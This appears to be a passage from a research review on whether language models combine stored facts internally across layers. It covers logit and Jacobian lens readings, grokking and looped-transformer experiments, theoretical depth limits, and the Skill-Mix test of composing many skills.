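That fits the idea that the model finds the bridge entity too late, but it doesn't prove it, because a back-patched state passes through some layers twice and the extra computation might help for other reasons. Liu and colleagues suggest that it makes up for weak recall of the later facts in the shallow layers. They examined questions that Llama 3 8B and the older GPT-J got wrong despite answering every single-fact question correctly, and found that the later entities in the chain were readable less often than in successful cases. In some failures, then, the model may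 find the bridge entity early enough but still not recall the second fact. Balesni and colleagues' models didn't improve when the facts were forced into the right order of layers, so finding the bridge entity too late is probably one cause among several.

### Right answers without a visible bridge

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* looked for the intermediate result across a wide range of tasks. Each prompt contained ten examples, such as a film followed by its director's birth year, and then a new film. The experimenters applied the logit lens at every layer and recorded the reciprocal rank of the intermediate result, which is 1 if its token ranks first, 1/2 if second, and so on. They considered only questions where Llama 3 3B got each single step and the combination right.

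How clearly the intermediate result appeared inside the model varied sharply by task. When the model translated a word's opposite into Spanish, the opposite showed up clearly before the translation on nearly every question. When it went from a film to its director's birth year, the director almost never appeared. The intermediate result was usually either plain or close to absent, with 82% of questions across all tasks scoring either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. Its visibility accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in accuracy across tasks (r² = 0.22). It was also not a reliable sign of success, since the intermediate result was clearly readable in many cases where the model failed to combine the facts.

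The best predictor of the route was the geometry of the model's vocabulary. Each token's list of numbers can be pictured as a point in space. For some tasks, adding one fixed list of numbers to the point for any question gives a point close to its answer. The paper calls such a task a translation, in the geometrical sense. The experimenters estimated the shift for each task from 100 examples and measured how well it worked on the rest. The better it worked, the less often the bridge appeared (r² = 0.65), and the average r² across four other models was about the same. One reading is that training has turned "the birth year of the director of" into a single relation, so the model doesn't need to identify the director. I would be careful with the birth-year tasks, though, because directors' birth years fall within a fairly narrow range, and one shift might land near all of them even if the model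 had learned no such relation.

The absence of a bridge could also be a fault of the instrument. In July 2026 Anthropic published a more sensitive one, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer, the researchers measured how small changes to the state affect the final layer's state, at that position and later ones, and averaged the results over a thousand ordinary texts. This gives a matrix J for each layer, and the reading becomes

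softmax(W · norm(J · h)).

The Jacobian lens differs from the logit lens only in adding J, which represents the average effect of the layers that the logit lens skips. When *J-Space* applied both lenses to the spider prompt, the Jacobian lens showed "spiders" from layer 21 and ranked it first in layers 22 to 24, before the logit lens showed it at all. The Jacobian lens might also reveal some of the missing directors.

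However, some evidence suggests that the difference between the routes is real. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* repeated its analysis with another reading method and got broadly similar results, although the link with geometry was weaker (r² = 0.30). Patching also had clearly different effects on questions with a visible bridge than on those without one. The prompts may have favoured the direct route, because they showed only inputs and answers. A prompt that spells out "the birth year of the director of" might make the director reappear as an intermediate step.

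### Answers that appear before the bridge

If a model works through a chain one hop at a time, each bridge entity should become readable before the entities that depend on it. Liu and colleagues tested this on questions of two to four hops about real people and places. They used Patchscopes, a method that copies a state into a second prompt made of short descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and lets the model describe what it received. This shows what the model can extract from the state in another prompt, but not whether the original answer depended on that state.

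On four-hop questions, the final answer often became readable at an earlier layer than the first bridge entity, a reversal Liu and colleagues call layer-order inversion. In Llama 3 8B, the answer became readable at the last word of the question at layer 4.2 on average, and the bridge entity at the subject's name at layer 5.6. The averages for two-hop questions show no inversion, but the answer still came before the bridge in 37% of the two-hop questions where both were readable, compared with 46% of the three-hop questions and 70% of the four-hop ones.

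These figures are uncertain because Patchscopes tends to produce noise in shallow layers. A common country name can turn up there by chance, and a single chance appearance can change the first layer at which the name is recorded. When Liu and colleagues filtered out doubtful readings, the inversion remained, but under one filter the gap on four-hop questions shrank to less than a fifth of a layer.

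They propose that the model recalls many possibly relevant facts at once in its shallow layers and selects among them with attention in the deeper ones. In a simplified form, the probability of the answer is a sum over routes:

P(answer) ≈ P(stepwise) · P(answer | stepwise) + P(direct) · P(answer | direct) + other routes.

This would account for the two routes from Dallas to Austin, and for a model that answers correctly although it hasn't learned one of the facts. But Liu and colleagues did not measure how probable each route is, so the formula is untested. Their interventions suggest that early recall of the answer matters more in weaker models. In GPT-J, disturbing the shallow states at the end of the question had a larger effect than disturbing those at the subject, while in Llama 3 8B it had a much smaller effect.

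### From one answer to a whole model

A successful swap is strong evidence about a single answer. In *J-Space*, Anthropic's researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its answer changed from 8 to 6. If the model had merely memorized "eight" as the continuation of that sentence, there would be no reason for the swap to change its answer to the number of legs on an ant. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in that order, though a reading like this is weaker evidence than a swap.

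The same article reports that, in a larger set of questions, replacing France with China could change a capital to Beijing, a language to Chinese and a continent to Asia, as expected if different questions draw on one internal representation of the country. But across the whole set, swaps at ordinary strength produced the predicted answer in 76 of 192 trials, about 40%. Doubling the strength raised this to 101, or 53%. The failures are hard to interpret because the model may have used a direct route on those questions, or the swap may have changed only part of what it had stored about the country.

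In a broader intervention, researchers suppressed the active directions that the Jacobian lens identifies. Performance on a controlled multi-hop task fell almost to zero, but the model could still make many routine predictions and continue text fluently. This suggests that the model depends on such intermediate states in far more than a few chosen examples. But strong suppression can make the text incoherent, so some of the loss may come from general damage.

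The published examples are not a random sample. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their case studies as proof that a mechanism exists and make no claim about how common it is. Even a random sample of one kind of question wouldn't show how common the mechanism is for another kind. When Llama 3 3B was asked for the Spanish translation of a word's opposite, it produced the opposite as an intermediate step on nearly every question. On nearly every film question, it showed no sign of the director as an intermediate step, although both tasks apply one relation to the result of another, r₂(r₁(e₀)).

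## What must training contain for facts to combine?

A small transformer can learn to join two facts in a single forward pass, but learning both facts isn't enough. In most experiments with the standard design, it succeeds only if training has also used the second fact as a second hop. The researchers can be this specific because they invented every fact in the training data and know exactly which combinations it contains, which they can't know for a model like Claude.

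### Training long past the fit

Most of this work reuses the artificial world that Wang and colleagues built, which has 2,000 entities, 200 relations and 40,000 atomic facts. They randomly split the facts into groups of 38,000 and 2,000, and trained the model on every fact singly. They also trained it on two-hop questions, each consisting of three tokens, a subject and two relations ("Barack, wife, born in"), which the model has to answer with the final entity. These questions used only facts from the larger group, called practised facts here. The other 2,000, which the model met only singly, are called isolated facts.

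The main run included 7.2 composed questions for each practised fact, or 273,600 in all. That is a little under 40% of the questions the practised facts allow, which left plenty of unseen combinations for testing. A separate test measured systematicity, using questions in which both facts were isolated.

The model had eight layers and the same design as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. After about 14,000 training steps of 512 items each, or about 23 passes through the data, it answered over 99% of the training items correctly, but it had scored at most 9.2% on unseen combinations of practised facts. It had apparently memorized its training data and learned little else. Wang and colleagues kept training, and the score rose until it was almost perfect, after about 50 times as many steps, or more than 1,100 passes. This is grokking, generalization that appears long after a model has fitted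 its training data. Power and colleagues first described it in 2022, on small algorithmic tasks.

Questions about isolated facts were another matter. The model still got none of them right after 2 million steps.

The ratio of composed questions to practised facts had a large effect on how long grokking took. With 18 composed questions per practised fact, the model reached 96.7% on unseen combinations before it had finished fitting the training data, although at that ratio training covers about 95% of all possible combinations. Adding entities while keeping the ratio fixed did not change the pattern. Larger models needed fewer steps but otherwise behaved the same, and none of these changes helped with isolated facts.

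### Counting what the model has to store

Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens and patching to versions of the model saved during the long training to find out what had changed. In the final version, they found a two-stage circuit whose stages meet at layer 5. The lower layers look up the first fact and store the bridge entity at the position of the first relation. They also pass the second relation to the upper layers unchanged. The upper layers then use both to look up the second fact. In the running example, "Michelle" is present at the word "wife" by layer 5, and the upper layers retrieve 1964.

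When grokking began, the bridge entity could already be read from the layer 5 state, but replacing that state rarely changed the answer. The state's influence on the answer grew as training continued. The early model therefore seems to have memorized a direct link from the three input tokens to the answer, while the second stage formed slowly alongside that link.

It may seem odd that training would replace a method that already gets every training item right. Wang and colleagues explain it by the number of facts each method has to store. Memorizing requires an entry for each practised fact and each composed question:

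38,000 + 7.2 × 38,000 = 311,600.

The two-stage circuit needs one copy of the practised facts in the lower layers and, at most, a second copy in the upper layers:

2 × 38,000 = 76,000.

Training also includes weight decay, which continually shrinks the parameters towards zero and so favours a method that needs to store less. At 18 composed questions per fact, memorizing would take 722,000 entries, while the circuit would still need no more than 76,000. This difference is consistent with the faster learning at that ratio. Stronger weight decay also sped up grokking, as expected under this explanation. The number of entries is only a rough measure of complexity, since both methods involve more than stored facts.

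The same account explains the failure with isolated facts. Training leads the upper layers to store a fact only if some composed question uses it as a second hop. If "Michelle was born in 1964" is an isolated fact, the model stores it only in the lower layers. When asked when Barack's wife was born, the model still finds Michelle by layer 5, but by then the forward pass has left the layers that contain her birth year.

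Wang and colleagues found further support for this when they trained a model to compare two entities, for example to say which of two people is younger. The comparison also requires two facts, but neither depends on the other, so the lower layers can look up both at once. After long training, that model succeeded with isolated facts too, so the difficulty is in having to use one fact to find the next.

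### The second hop

In Wang and colleagues' systematicity test, both facts were isolated, so the test could not show which one caused the failure. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested the two cases separately in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* Their model learned to use an isolated fact as the first hop, but never as the second. Learning to use one as the first hop took longer than learning to combine practised facts.

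They then removed certain facts from the second hop of every training question and changed nothing else. The model failed on test questions that needed those facts second, even when it had seen them as first hops. Its other answers were unaffected. The more often a fact had appeared as a second hop, the earlier the model answered new questions that used it there. A model trained only on composed questions, with no atomic facts, still learned to answer unseen combinations. Including the atomic facts made this happen much sooner, but only the composed questions were necessary.

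Ye and colleagues give a further reason not to rely on the logit lens. They could read the correct bridge entity from layer 5 in 92% of cases while the model was still only memorizing. Later, the internal states for the same entity became similar to one another, even when different facts had led to it. Only then could the researchers move a state from one question into another and get the answer it implied.

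Zhang and colleagues' 2026 experiments covered all four arrangements of practised and isolated facts, and confirmed that a model's ability to combine two facts depends on whether the second was practised. In their account, when the model completes "Michelle was born in", the lower layers have already retrieved 1964, so the upper layers only have to pass it to the output. Training on single facts therefore doesn't teach the upper layers to work out the year from "Michelle" and "born in". Consistent with this, a simple linear formula could predict the final layer's state from layer 5 almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-hop questions.

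Their intervention is better evidence than the formula. They trained only the upper layers on the isolated facts, supplying each subject and relation as internal states like those the lower layers produce. The model became much better at using isolated facts as second hops, even though this training included no composed questions.

### Invented people in English sentences

Symbols with fixed positions are very different from ordinary text, so Karmim and colleagues wrote English biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six attributes (birthday, university, employer and so on), a friend and an enemy. They wrote each biography in five wordings, with the attributes in different orders, because models don't reliably recall facts that appear in only one form in training. For one group of people, pretraining could also include composed statements, such as one giving the birthday of somebody's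 friend. People in the held-out group appeared only in the biographies. Their friends and enemies belonged to the same group, so no composed statement involved any of them.

The GPT-2-style models recalled 97% of single facts about held-out people but combined almost none. Karmim and colleagues tried nine ways of enriching the pretraining text. The best raised two-hop accuracy for the exposed people to 76%, but accuracy for held-out people stayed at 1 to 2% with all nine. Some of the additions made GPT-2 forget single facts about the held-out group, which could by itself cause two-hop failures. But forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because under one of these methods a model built like Llama 3 recalled 99% of single facts about held-out people and its two-hop accuracy was still 1%.

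Two-hop accuracy depended heavily on how the composed statements were worded. When they named the intermediate friend, accuracy was only 2%, even for exposed people. When they left the friend out, it rose to 54% for English sentences and 71% for bare lists of subject, relations and object. The model probably has to be trained to find the friend itself, and text that names the friend doesn't train it to do that.

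Even the 76% may not reflect a general method of combining facts, since accuracy on three-hop questions remained at about 1% for everyone. Karmim and colleagues suspect that their additions taught the models associations about particular people instead.

### Running the same layers twice

If a model stores a fact only in its lower layers, one remedy is to use those layers again. A looped transformer uses the same parameters at more than one depth, so a fact stored once is available for both hops. Wang and colleagues made the last four of their model's eight layers share parameters with the first four. The model then began to answer questions that required combining isolated facts, though it learned this much more slowly than it learned to combine practised ones.

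Zhang and colleagues tested the same arrangement with two model designs, on invented symbols and on English sentences made from Wikidata5M, a collection of real-world facts. Their looped models reached the following accuracy:

| Facts in the question | GPT-style, symbols | Llama-style, symbols | GPT-style, English | Llama-style, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both practised | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
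| First isolated, second practised | 97% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| First practised, second isolated | 97% | 83% | 79% | 74% |
| Both isolated | 84% | 54% | 66% | 62% |

A standard transformer stays near chance on symbols in the last two rows, so the loop is a large improvement. Many errors remain, and there are more with a modern design or with English.

Sharing parameters seems to work by making the model represent an entity the same way whether the entity came from the input or from an earlier look-up. Zhang and colleagues compared the bridge entity's state at layer 5 with its state at layer 1 when it appears in the prompt. The similarity was about 0 in the standard model and 0.81 in the looped one, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means pointing in the same direction.

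*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) reports the same kind of success on a world of the same size, using a model that runs through its four layers repeatedly. Sharing parameters across the repetitions was enough, and the number of repetitions didn't have to vary. If GPT-6 Astra does use looping, it may benefit in the same way.

### Changing the position of a fact

Most of these authors attribute at least part of the failure to the standard transformer, whose layers can't share what they store. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) kept the standard design and changed the training data. In Wang and colleagues' format, "born in" is the second token of a single fact such as "Michelle, born in, 1964", but the third token of a composed question. Venuto and Venuto added a copy of each single fact with a meaningless placeholder in front, so that "born in" came third there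 too. They added no composed questions about isolated facts. Accuracy on questions with two isolated facts rose from near zero to 100%.

This worked only when both practised and isolated facts appeared in the new format. If only the isolated facts had the placeholder, the model still failed on them. Without any composed questions in training, it failed on the practised facts too. Venuto and Venuto suggest that because the practised facts occur in both composed questions and the new format, they lead the model to process the two alike.

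Their result narrows the conclusion that Ye and colleagues and Karmim and colleagues drew. A fact may have to appear in the position of a second hop, but it apparently need not appear in a composed question. But the complete success comes from a small world of 200 entities, where every entity has a fact under each of 20 relations. In the full-size world, accuracy began to rise later and had not reached 100% when the run ended. Position is also unlikely to be the whole explanation in ordinary text, because Karmim and colleagues' biographies presented the facts in varying orders and their models still could not combine facts about held-out people.

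### Grokking without the expected circuit

High accuracy on unseen combinations doesn't prove that a model has built the two-stage circuit. He, Zhang and colleagues (*Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, 2026) trained looped models on a world of 2,000 entities and used the logit lens to check for the bridge entity in the middle layers. In an ordinary run, the model fitted its training data in about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, it began to produce the right bridge entity for questions about isolated facts. Its answers became reliable after about a million steps.

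In another run, He and colleagues added composed questions that used the isolated facts only as second hops. Accuracy rose late, as in grokking, but they could not read a bridge entity with the logit lens when the model answered correctly. They call this "fake grokking". The logit lens result alone would not be convincing, because the model could have represented the bridge in a form the lens misses. But the two models also behaved differently after learning 2,000 new facts. The model with a readable bridge could immediately use a new fact as a first hop. The model without one memorized the new facts but could not combine them with old ones.

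When the extra questions used isolated facts in both positions, a model learned the same circuit in 300,000 steps and did as well with new facts afterwards. Long training was therefore not valuable in itself. Grokking seems to make up for a shortage of composed examples, but it takes a lot of computing time.

Even the models with the expected circuit failed when a new fact had to serve as the second hop, although they found the bridge entity. Balesni and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments had left open whether Llama could use a newly taught fact as the second hop after a familiar first one. The failure in He and colleagues' small models suggests that the second position is harder for Llama too. Looping helps with facts that were present throughout training, but apparently much less with facts that a model learns later.

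### What each further hop costs

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, measured how much training longer chains of facts require. They arranged 500 invented people in five groups of 100 and linked each person to people in the next group through 20 relations. A typical question was "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The test questions used new combinations of facts, but the individual facts could appear in training questions, so the study did not test whether models can combine facts they have seen only in isolation.

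For two hops, 20,000 training questions were enough for nearly perfect accuracy. For three hops, 100,000 questions gave 4.9% accuracy and 200,000 gave 94.6%. For four hops, a million questions gave 6.3% and two million gave 100%. Each further hop required about ten times as many questions. In a smaller world with ten relations, going from two hops to three required five times as many questions, and going from three to four required four times as many. These ratios are rough because only a few amounts of data were tested.

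The model needed so many examples mainly because there were so many possible sequences of relations. When the first two hops could each involve only one relation, it learned four-hop questions from 20,000 examples. Training on two-hop questions, then three-hop, then four-hop also reduced the number of four-hop questions needed from two million to 100,000. Mixing the easier questions in from the beginning brought only modest gains.

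The models looked up the entities in order, with the first in the lowest layers and each later one further up. Yao and colleagues also prove that depth has to grow with the number of hops. If k is the number of hops, p the bits of precision, d the number of hidden units and H the number of attention heads, then in the worst case the number of layers L must satisfy

L ≥ k / (8pdH).

The proof assumes that the model's attention pattern doesn't depend on which person the question is about. Under that assumption, depth must grow in proportion to k, but the bound is very weak in practice. For a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 at 16-bit precision, 8pdH is about 1.2 million, so the bound doesn't require a second layer until the chain has more than that many hops. The observed layer-by-layer pattern is much better evidence that four hops take more depth than two.

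### A limit on a single layer

A different theorem concerns facts in the prompt. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, imagine a prompt that lists everyone's mother, then everyone's profession, and finally asks for the profession of John's mother. They prove that a transformer with only one attention layer can't answer all such questions correctly if

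H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n,

where n is the number of people (and of possible answers), and d is now the number of values that each attention head outputs.

The right-hand side is the number of bits needed to write out the whole table of professions. The left-hand side is the most bits that the layer can carry from that table to the word "John". At that word, the layer computes how much attention to give each sentence before it has the identity of John's mother, so it can't pick out her profession. It would have to carry over the entire table, and there isn't room for that.

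A layer like those in Wang and colleagues' model, with 12 heads of 64 values each at 16 bits, can carry 12,480 bits, which is too few for more than about 1,200 people. With n people and random tables, a layer that is R bits short must answer at least a share R / (3n log₂ n) of the questions wrongly. This lower bound is about 14% for 2,000 people and never exceeds a third.

This argument does not rule out a model with two layers, since the first can find John's mother and the second can then look for her profession. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not hold for more than one layer. They give a separate argument for any fixed number of layers, but it depends on an unproven conjecture in complexity theory, concerns harder problems than two-hop questions, and applies only to sufficiently large inputs.

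*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends the first approach to deeper models by using longer chains of functions. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), the paper proves that a transformer with any fixed number of layers L can compose L functions in sequence only if its width grows as a power of the prompt's length. The proof doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture.

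These proofs about prompts don't explain why models fail to combine facts in their weights. The single-layer theorem assumes that the layer must handle any table a prompt might contain, whereas training can fit a model's weights to one fixed set of facts. Large models also combine facts in the prompt much better than facts in their weights. If the limit on prompts were the main obstacle, we would expect the reverse.

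### From small models to large ones

The experiments with invented facts used models of up to about 770 million parameters, and size made little difference within that range. Karmim and colleagues measured 1% accuracy on two-hop questions about held-out people at 124, 354 and 774 million parameters. Yao and colleagues found that larger models and pretrained versions of GPT-2 still needed much more data for longer chains. These results make it less likely that the smallest models failed only because they were small, but today's leading models are far larger than any of those tested.

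The importance of the second hop could help explain why large models combine facts more easily through a country than through a year, and through Scala than through Hay. Ordinary text is full of phrases such as "the president's wife was born in Chicago", which use a fact about Michelle as a second hop without naming her. Widely discussed people and countries appear in many such phrases and obscure ones in few or none, so a large model's training might have included the necessary examples for only some facts. But this explanation is inferred from small models, and the studies of large ones did not count how often each fact served as a second hop in training.

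Natural text differs from the invented worlds in other ways that could make facts easier or harder to combine. Related facts often occur in the same document, and Karmim and colleagues leave open whether this could replace composed statements. Real relations also have regularities that a model can use, while the facts in Wang and colleagues' world are random. For example, married people tend to be born within a few years of each other. But Wang and colleagues trained their model for over a thousand passes through its data, whereas developers usually train a large model on most of its text only once or a few times. Famous facts still recur in thousands of documents, but rare ones may appear too seldom for anything like grokking.

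Large models have recently improved on Greenblatt's two-hop test, which would be hard to predict from the small models, where greater size brought no comparable gain. The newer models may have been trained on more text that uses the relevant facts as second hops, may differ in design, or may benefit from a scale that the controlled experiments never reached. Nobody can tell these explanations apart without access to the training data.

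## Why would scale bring combinations absent from the training data?

A language model that keeps getting better at predicting new text must handle combinations of skills absent from its training data, because no training text could contain them all. Arora and Goyal therefore argue in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) that models should become competent at ever larger combinations as their size and training data grow. Their argument concerns skills such as interpreting a metaphor or working out what a pronoun refers to. It doesn't carry over easily to combining pairs of stored facts. Small models trained on invented worlds did not get better at that as they grew.

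### Skills on one side, texts on the other

Arora and Goyal model language as a graph that links skills to pieces of text, each between a paragraph and a few pages long. A link means that a reader needs that skill to understand that text. They assume that every text needs the same number of skills, k, and that each text's skills are a random draw from the whole set. They don't need a list of the skills or an account of what combining them involves.

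They take an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To understand it, a reader has to work out who "they" are, follow the word "because" and know something about councils and demonstrations. Another sentence with an ambiguous pronoun might be about surgery or football and need different knowledge, so treating the combination of skills in a sentence as a random draw is a reasonable simplification.

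If a multiple-choice question follows each text, such as "Who feared violence?", a model's competence on a skill is the share of questions it answers correctly across all the texts linked to that skill. Its competence on a pair or larger set of skills is the share it answers correctly across the texts linked to every skill in the set. A wrong answer counts against every skill the text needs, even if the model failed at only one, so these measures probably understate what the model can do.

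### Error above the entropy of language

Even a perfect model couldn't predict every word, because writers have choices about what to say next. The entropy of language measures this unavoidable uncertainty, and only error above it can come from misunderstanding. A human reader is certain who feared violence, so a model that gives each answer a probability of 50% has one bit of excess error on that question.

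Researchers have found that a model's error on new text falls smoothly as they enlarge the model and its training data. Arora and Goyal use the formula that fits DeepMind's Chinchilla models, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

L = 1.61 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28.

The constant 1.61 stands for the entropy of language, and the other two terms are the excess. With 10 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the excess is about 0.50 and the total 2.11. With ten times as many of each, the excess is about 0.25 and the total 1.86. The total has fallen by only 12%, but the excess, which reflects misunderstanding, has halved. Arora and Goyal assume that wrong answers to the multiple-choice questions fall in proportion to this excess.

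### Why an average is not enough

Suppose a model makes mistakes on 5% of texts. That figure is an average, and the failure rate may vary between skills because the model has trained on text made from the same skills, so its mistakes may cluster around some of them. For example, it might fail almost every text that needs irony and do well on the rest. Since nobody knows where the mistakes fall, Arora and Goyal allow for every possible distribution of mistakes across texts, including the worst.

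Random links limit how bad the worst arrangement can be. A text that needs irony also needs k − 1 other skills, drawn at random, so a small set of texts can't contain most of the links of many skills at once. Let θ be the share of texts with mistakes. Arora and Goyal prove that at least a share 1 − α of the skills have an error rate of βθ or less whenever

H(θ) + kθ [H(αβ) − αβ log(1/α) − (1 − αβ) log(1/(1 − α))] < 0,

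where H(x) = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x). The first term reflects how many ways there are to choose the texts with mistakes. The bracket, which is negative, reflects how unlikely it is that random links would fit any one of those choices.

If each text needs eight skills and the model makes mistakes on 5% of texts, the condition holds for α = 0.2 and β of about 3.3. At least 80% of the skills then have an error rate of at most about 17%, no matter which texts the model gets wrong. The guarantee improves when texts need more skills, because each text then has more links. If each text needed only two skills and the model made mistakes on 10% of texts, the theorem would guarantee nothing useful. Arora and Goyal conclude that complex text should teach skills more effectively than simple text, provided the error falls equally fast on both.

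### From single skills to pairs, fours and eights

The same argument extends to combinations of skills. Suppose scaling up a model cuts its mistakes from 10% of texts to 5%. If we join the texts at random, two at a time, and count a joined text as wrong when either half is wrong, about 10% of the joined texts are wrong, the same share as for single texts before scaling. Each joined text needs 2k random skills, which we can treat as k random pairs of skills. The graph is therefore the same as before, except that pairs of skills replace single skills, so the theorem gives the same guarantee for pairs.

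Their Corollary 13 states that, for any t, a model with error δ/t has the same guarantee on sets of t skills as a model with error δ has on single skills. If a tenfold increase in parameters and data halves the excess error, a model that has become competent at single skills should reach the same level on pairs at 10 times the scale, on sets of four at 100 times and on sets of eight at 1,000 times. These are minimum gains, so real models may improve faster. Each tenfold increase in parameters and data takes about 100 times the computation.

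The two skills in a pair may come from different halves of a joined text, such as metaphor from one and irony from the other. The model can then answer correctly without combining them, so the result is weaker than "competence on pairs" suggests.

Arora and Goyal also assume much of what they conclude. If new text is full of new combinations, and the model's error on new text keeps falling, the model must somehow be handling new combinations. They work out how fast this ability improves with scale, but they use the scaling formula to avoid having to explain how training produces such a model. They say their guarantee covers only text like the training text, and that even there the model may not learn some skills and combinations. The guarantee also covers only answering questions about a text, and they leave writing text to later work.

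### Counting the combinations

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *SKILL-MIX*, give a simple version of the counting argument. From 1,000 skills one can choose

1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 / 24 ≈ 41 billion

different sets of four, and over 8 trillion sets of five. A model that can handle a random set is therefore likely to be handling one it has never met.

For sets of four, this is not conclusive, because RedPajama, a public collection of training text with 1.2 trillion tokens, has up to 50 billion sentences, and one passage can contain many sets of four. Whether a given set has appeared depends on how common its skills are. The argument is much stronger for larger sets. Arora and Goyal consider a model that is trained on 10 trillion tokens and is competent at most sets of eight skills drawn from 10,000. There are about 2.5 × 10²⁷ such sets, so even if each token began a text that combined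 a different set, the training data would cover fewer than one in a hundred trillion of them.

### Skill-Mix

Yu and colleagues, who include Arora and Goyal, turned the argument into a test. They collected 101 skills that have Wikipedia entries or listings, mostly from rhetoric, literature and logic, and 100 fairly rare topics such as sewing and beekeeping. They pick some skills and one topic at random, then ask the model to illustrate all the skills in a short text on that topic, using fewer sentences than there are skills.

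For example, the researchers asked GPT-4 for three sentences about dueling that showed self-serving bias, metaphor, statistical syllogism (reasoning from what is mostly true to a single case) and everyday physics. GPT-4 wrote as a duelist who calls the fight a "dance with steel" and says his victory is as certain as an object's fall. He says he is nimble because most duelists of his reputation are, and that only an uneven battlefield could defeat him. The answer was one sentence too long, but GPT-4 corrected the length when asked to check its work. The researchers themselves took more than seven minutes on average to answer a four-skill question.

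A second model grades each text, giving one point for each skill and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length. The main score is the share of combinations that earn every point. Yu and colleagues gave each model three tries at each of 100 combinations and counted the best. They then made the grading stricter by refusing points for a skill that the text mentions by name, and looked separately at combinations without the 17 most common skills. GPT-4's scores, with GPT-4 as the grader, were:

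| Skills requested | Full marks | Naming a skill earns no point | Common skills also removed | Expected appearances of each combination in RedPajama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 63% | 66% | 330 |
| 4 | 52% | 45% | 48% | 4.7 |
| 5 | 36% | 24% | 12% | 0.07 |
| 6 | 29% | 19% | 8% | 0.001 |

The other models tested did far worse. GPT-3.5 got full marks on 20% of three-skill combinations and 8% of four-skill ones, while Llama 2 70B got full marks on 2% and 0%. Among the three sizes of Llama 2, larger models did better when asked for two skills, as the theory would suggest, but Falcon 180B did worse than the smaller Llama 2 70B on two of the three tests. These models are all from 2023, and today's are much stronger.

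### Did GPT-4 write anything new?

The last column of the table comes from Yu and colleagues' estimate of how often a combination occurs in training text. They sampled passages from RedPajama and had GPT-4 judge which skills and topics each contained. With the common skills removed, the average skill appeared in at most 1.44% of passages and the average topic in at most 0.22%. If skills and topics occur independently, a particular set of k skills with a particular topic should appear about

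0.0144^k × 0.0022 × 50 billion

times. For five skills this is 0.07, so at most 7% of the combinations have appeared at all. GPT-4 got full marks on 12%. Even if it succeeded on every combination that had appeared, about two-fifths of its successes would be new. Yu and colleagues claim a more cautious "more than 1/3" at five skills and a majority at six, and take this as evidence against the charge that models only repeat their training text.

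The five-skill result depends on how much text GPT-4 was trained on, which OpenAI has not disclosed. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, repeated the estimate for a corpus of 2 trillion tokens and got 11%, so almost none of GPT-4's 12% would count as new combinations. With 15 trillion tokens, the amount Meta used for Llama 3.1, the estimate would be 85%, and the five-skill result would not be evidence of new combinations. The six-skill result holds for much larger corpora, because RedPajama would have to be about 80 times larger before the estimate reached GPT-4's score of 8%.

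The assumption that skills occur independently is a bigger worry for combinations of six. Suppose the skills occur only in 40% of passages, say essays, speeches and novels, and are independent within them. Any two skills would then occur together 2.5 times as often as the estimate assumes, and any six almost 100 times as often, which would be enough to account for GPT-4's score. Yu and colleagues checked independence for pairs, which should have revealed a pattern this simple but would have missed clustering that only affects larger sets.

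The scores are also based on few successful texts. If the researchers removed the common skills by filtering their original 100 combinations, as their description suggests, only about 39 five-skill and 32 six-skill combinations would remain. Scores of 12% and 8% would then represent about five and three successful texts, respectively, each the best of three tries.

### Can a model grade this?

GPT-4 graded its own texts, and the scores depended heavily on the grader. GPT-4 gave its own texts full marks on 36% of five-skill combinations, while Llama 2 70B gave them full marks on 63%. Llama 2 70B gave its own two-skill texts full marks 90% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 28% of the time. Yu and colleagues noticed that both graders scored models from their own family more generously, and that the effect was stronger for Llama.

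They also asked five language researchers to grade five of GPT-4's four-skill texts. Each point was worth 0 or 1, and the standard deviation among the humans' marks averaged 0.261 per point. GPT-4's marks differed from the human average by 0.257 and Llama's by 0.268. Yu and colleagues conclude that both models are reasonable graders. But the two models gave very different scores elsewhere, and a test that hardly distinguishes them can't be sensitive enough to show that either is accurate. The humans were also stricter about whether a text made sense, a point the models gave over 90% of the time. Full marks require every point, so leniency on this one raises the main score.

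The ranking of the models is therefore more reliable than the percentages. GPT-4 led by a wide margin on combinations of four or more skills, whichever grader was used. Its success rate on six-skill combinations is much less certain. It could be 8% or 2%, and the novelty estimate depends on that rate.

### Practising on two and three skills

If training a model on texts that combine a few skills taught it to combine a larger number, that would be a more direct sign of a general ability. Zhao and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning two smaller models, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, on about 14,000 texts in which GPT-4 had illustrated one, two or three skills. The combinations used only literary and rhetorical skills. The researchers included the other skills, such as logic and reasoning about other people's thoughts, only one at a time.

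On combinations of held-out skills, the share of full marks rose as follows:

| Skills requested | Llama 2 13B, before and after | Mistral 7B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4% → 37% | 8% → 49% |
| 4 | 1% → 9% | 1% → 26% |
| 5 | 0% → 2% | 1% → 13% |

The models were trained to combine at most three skills at once, and never these skills together, yet they got better at combining four and, in Mistral's case, five. This result goes beyond Arora and Goyal's theory, which covers only combinations no larger than those in the training text.

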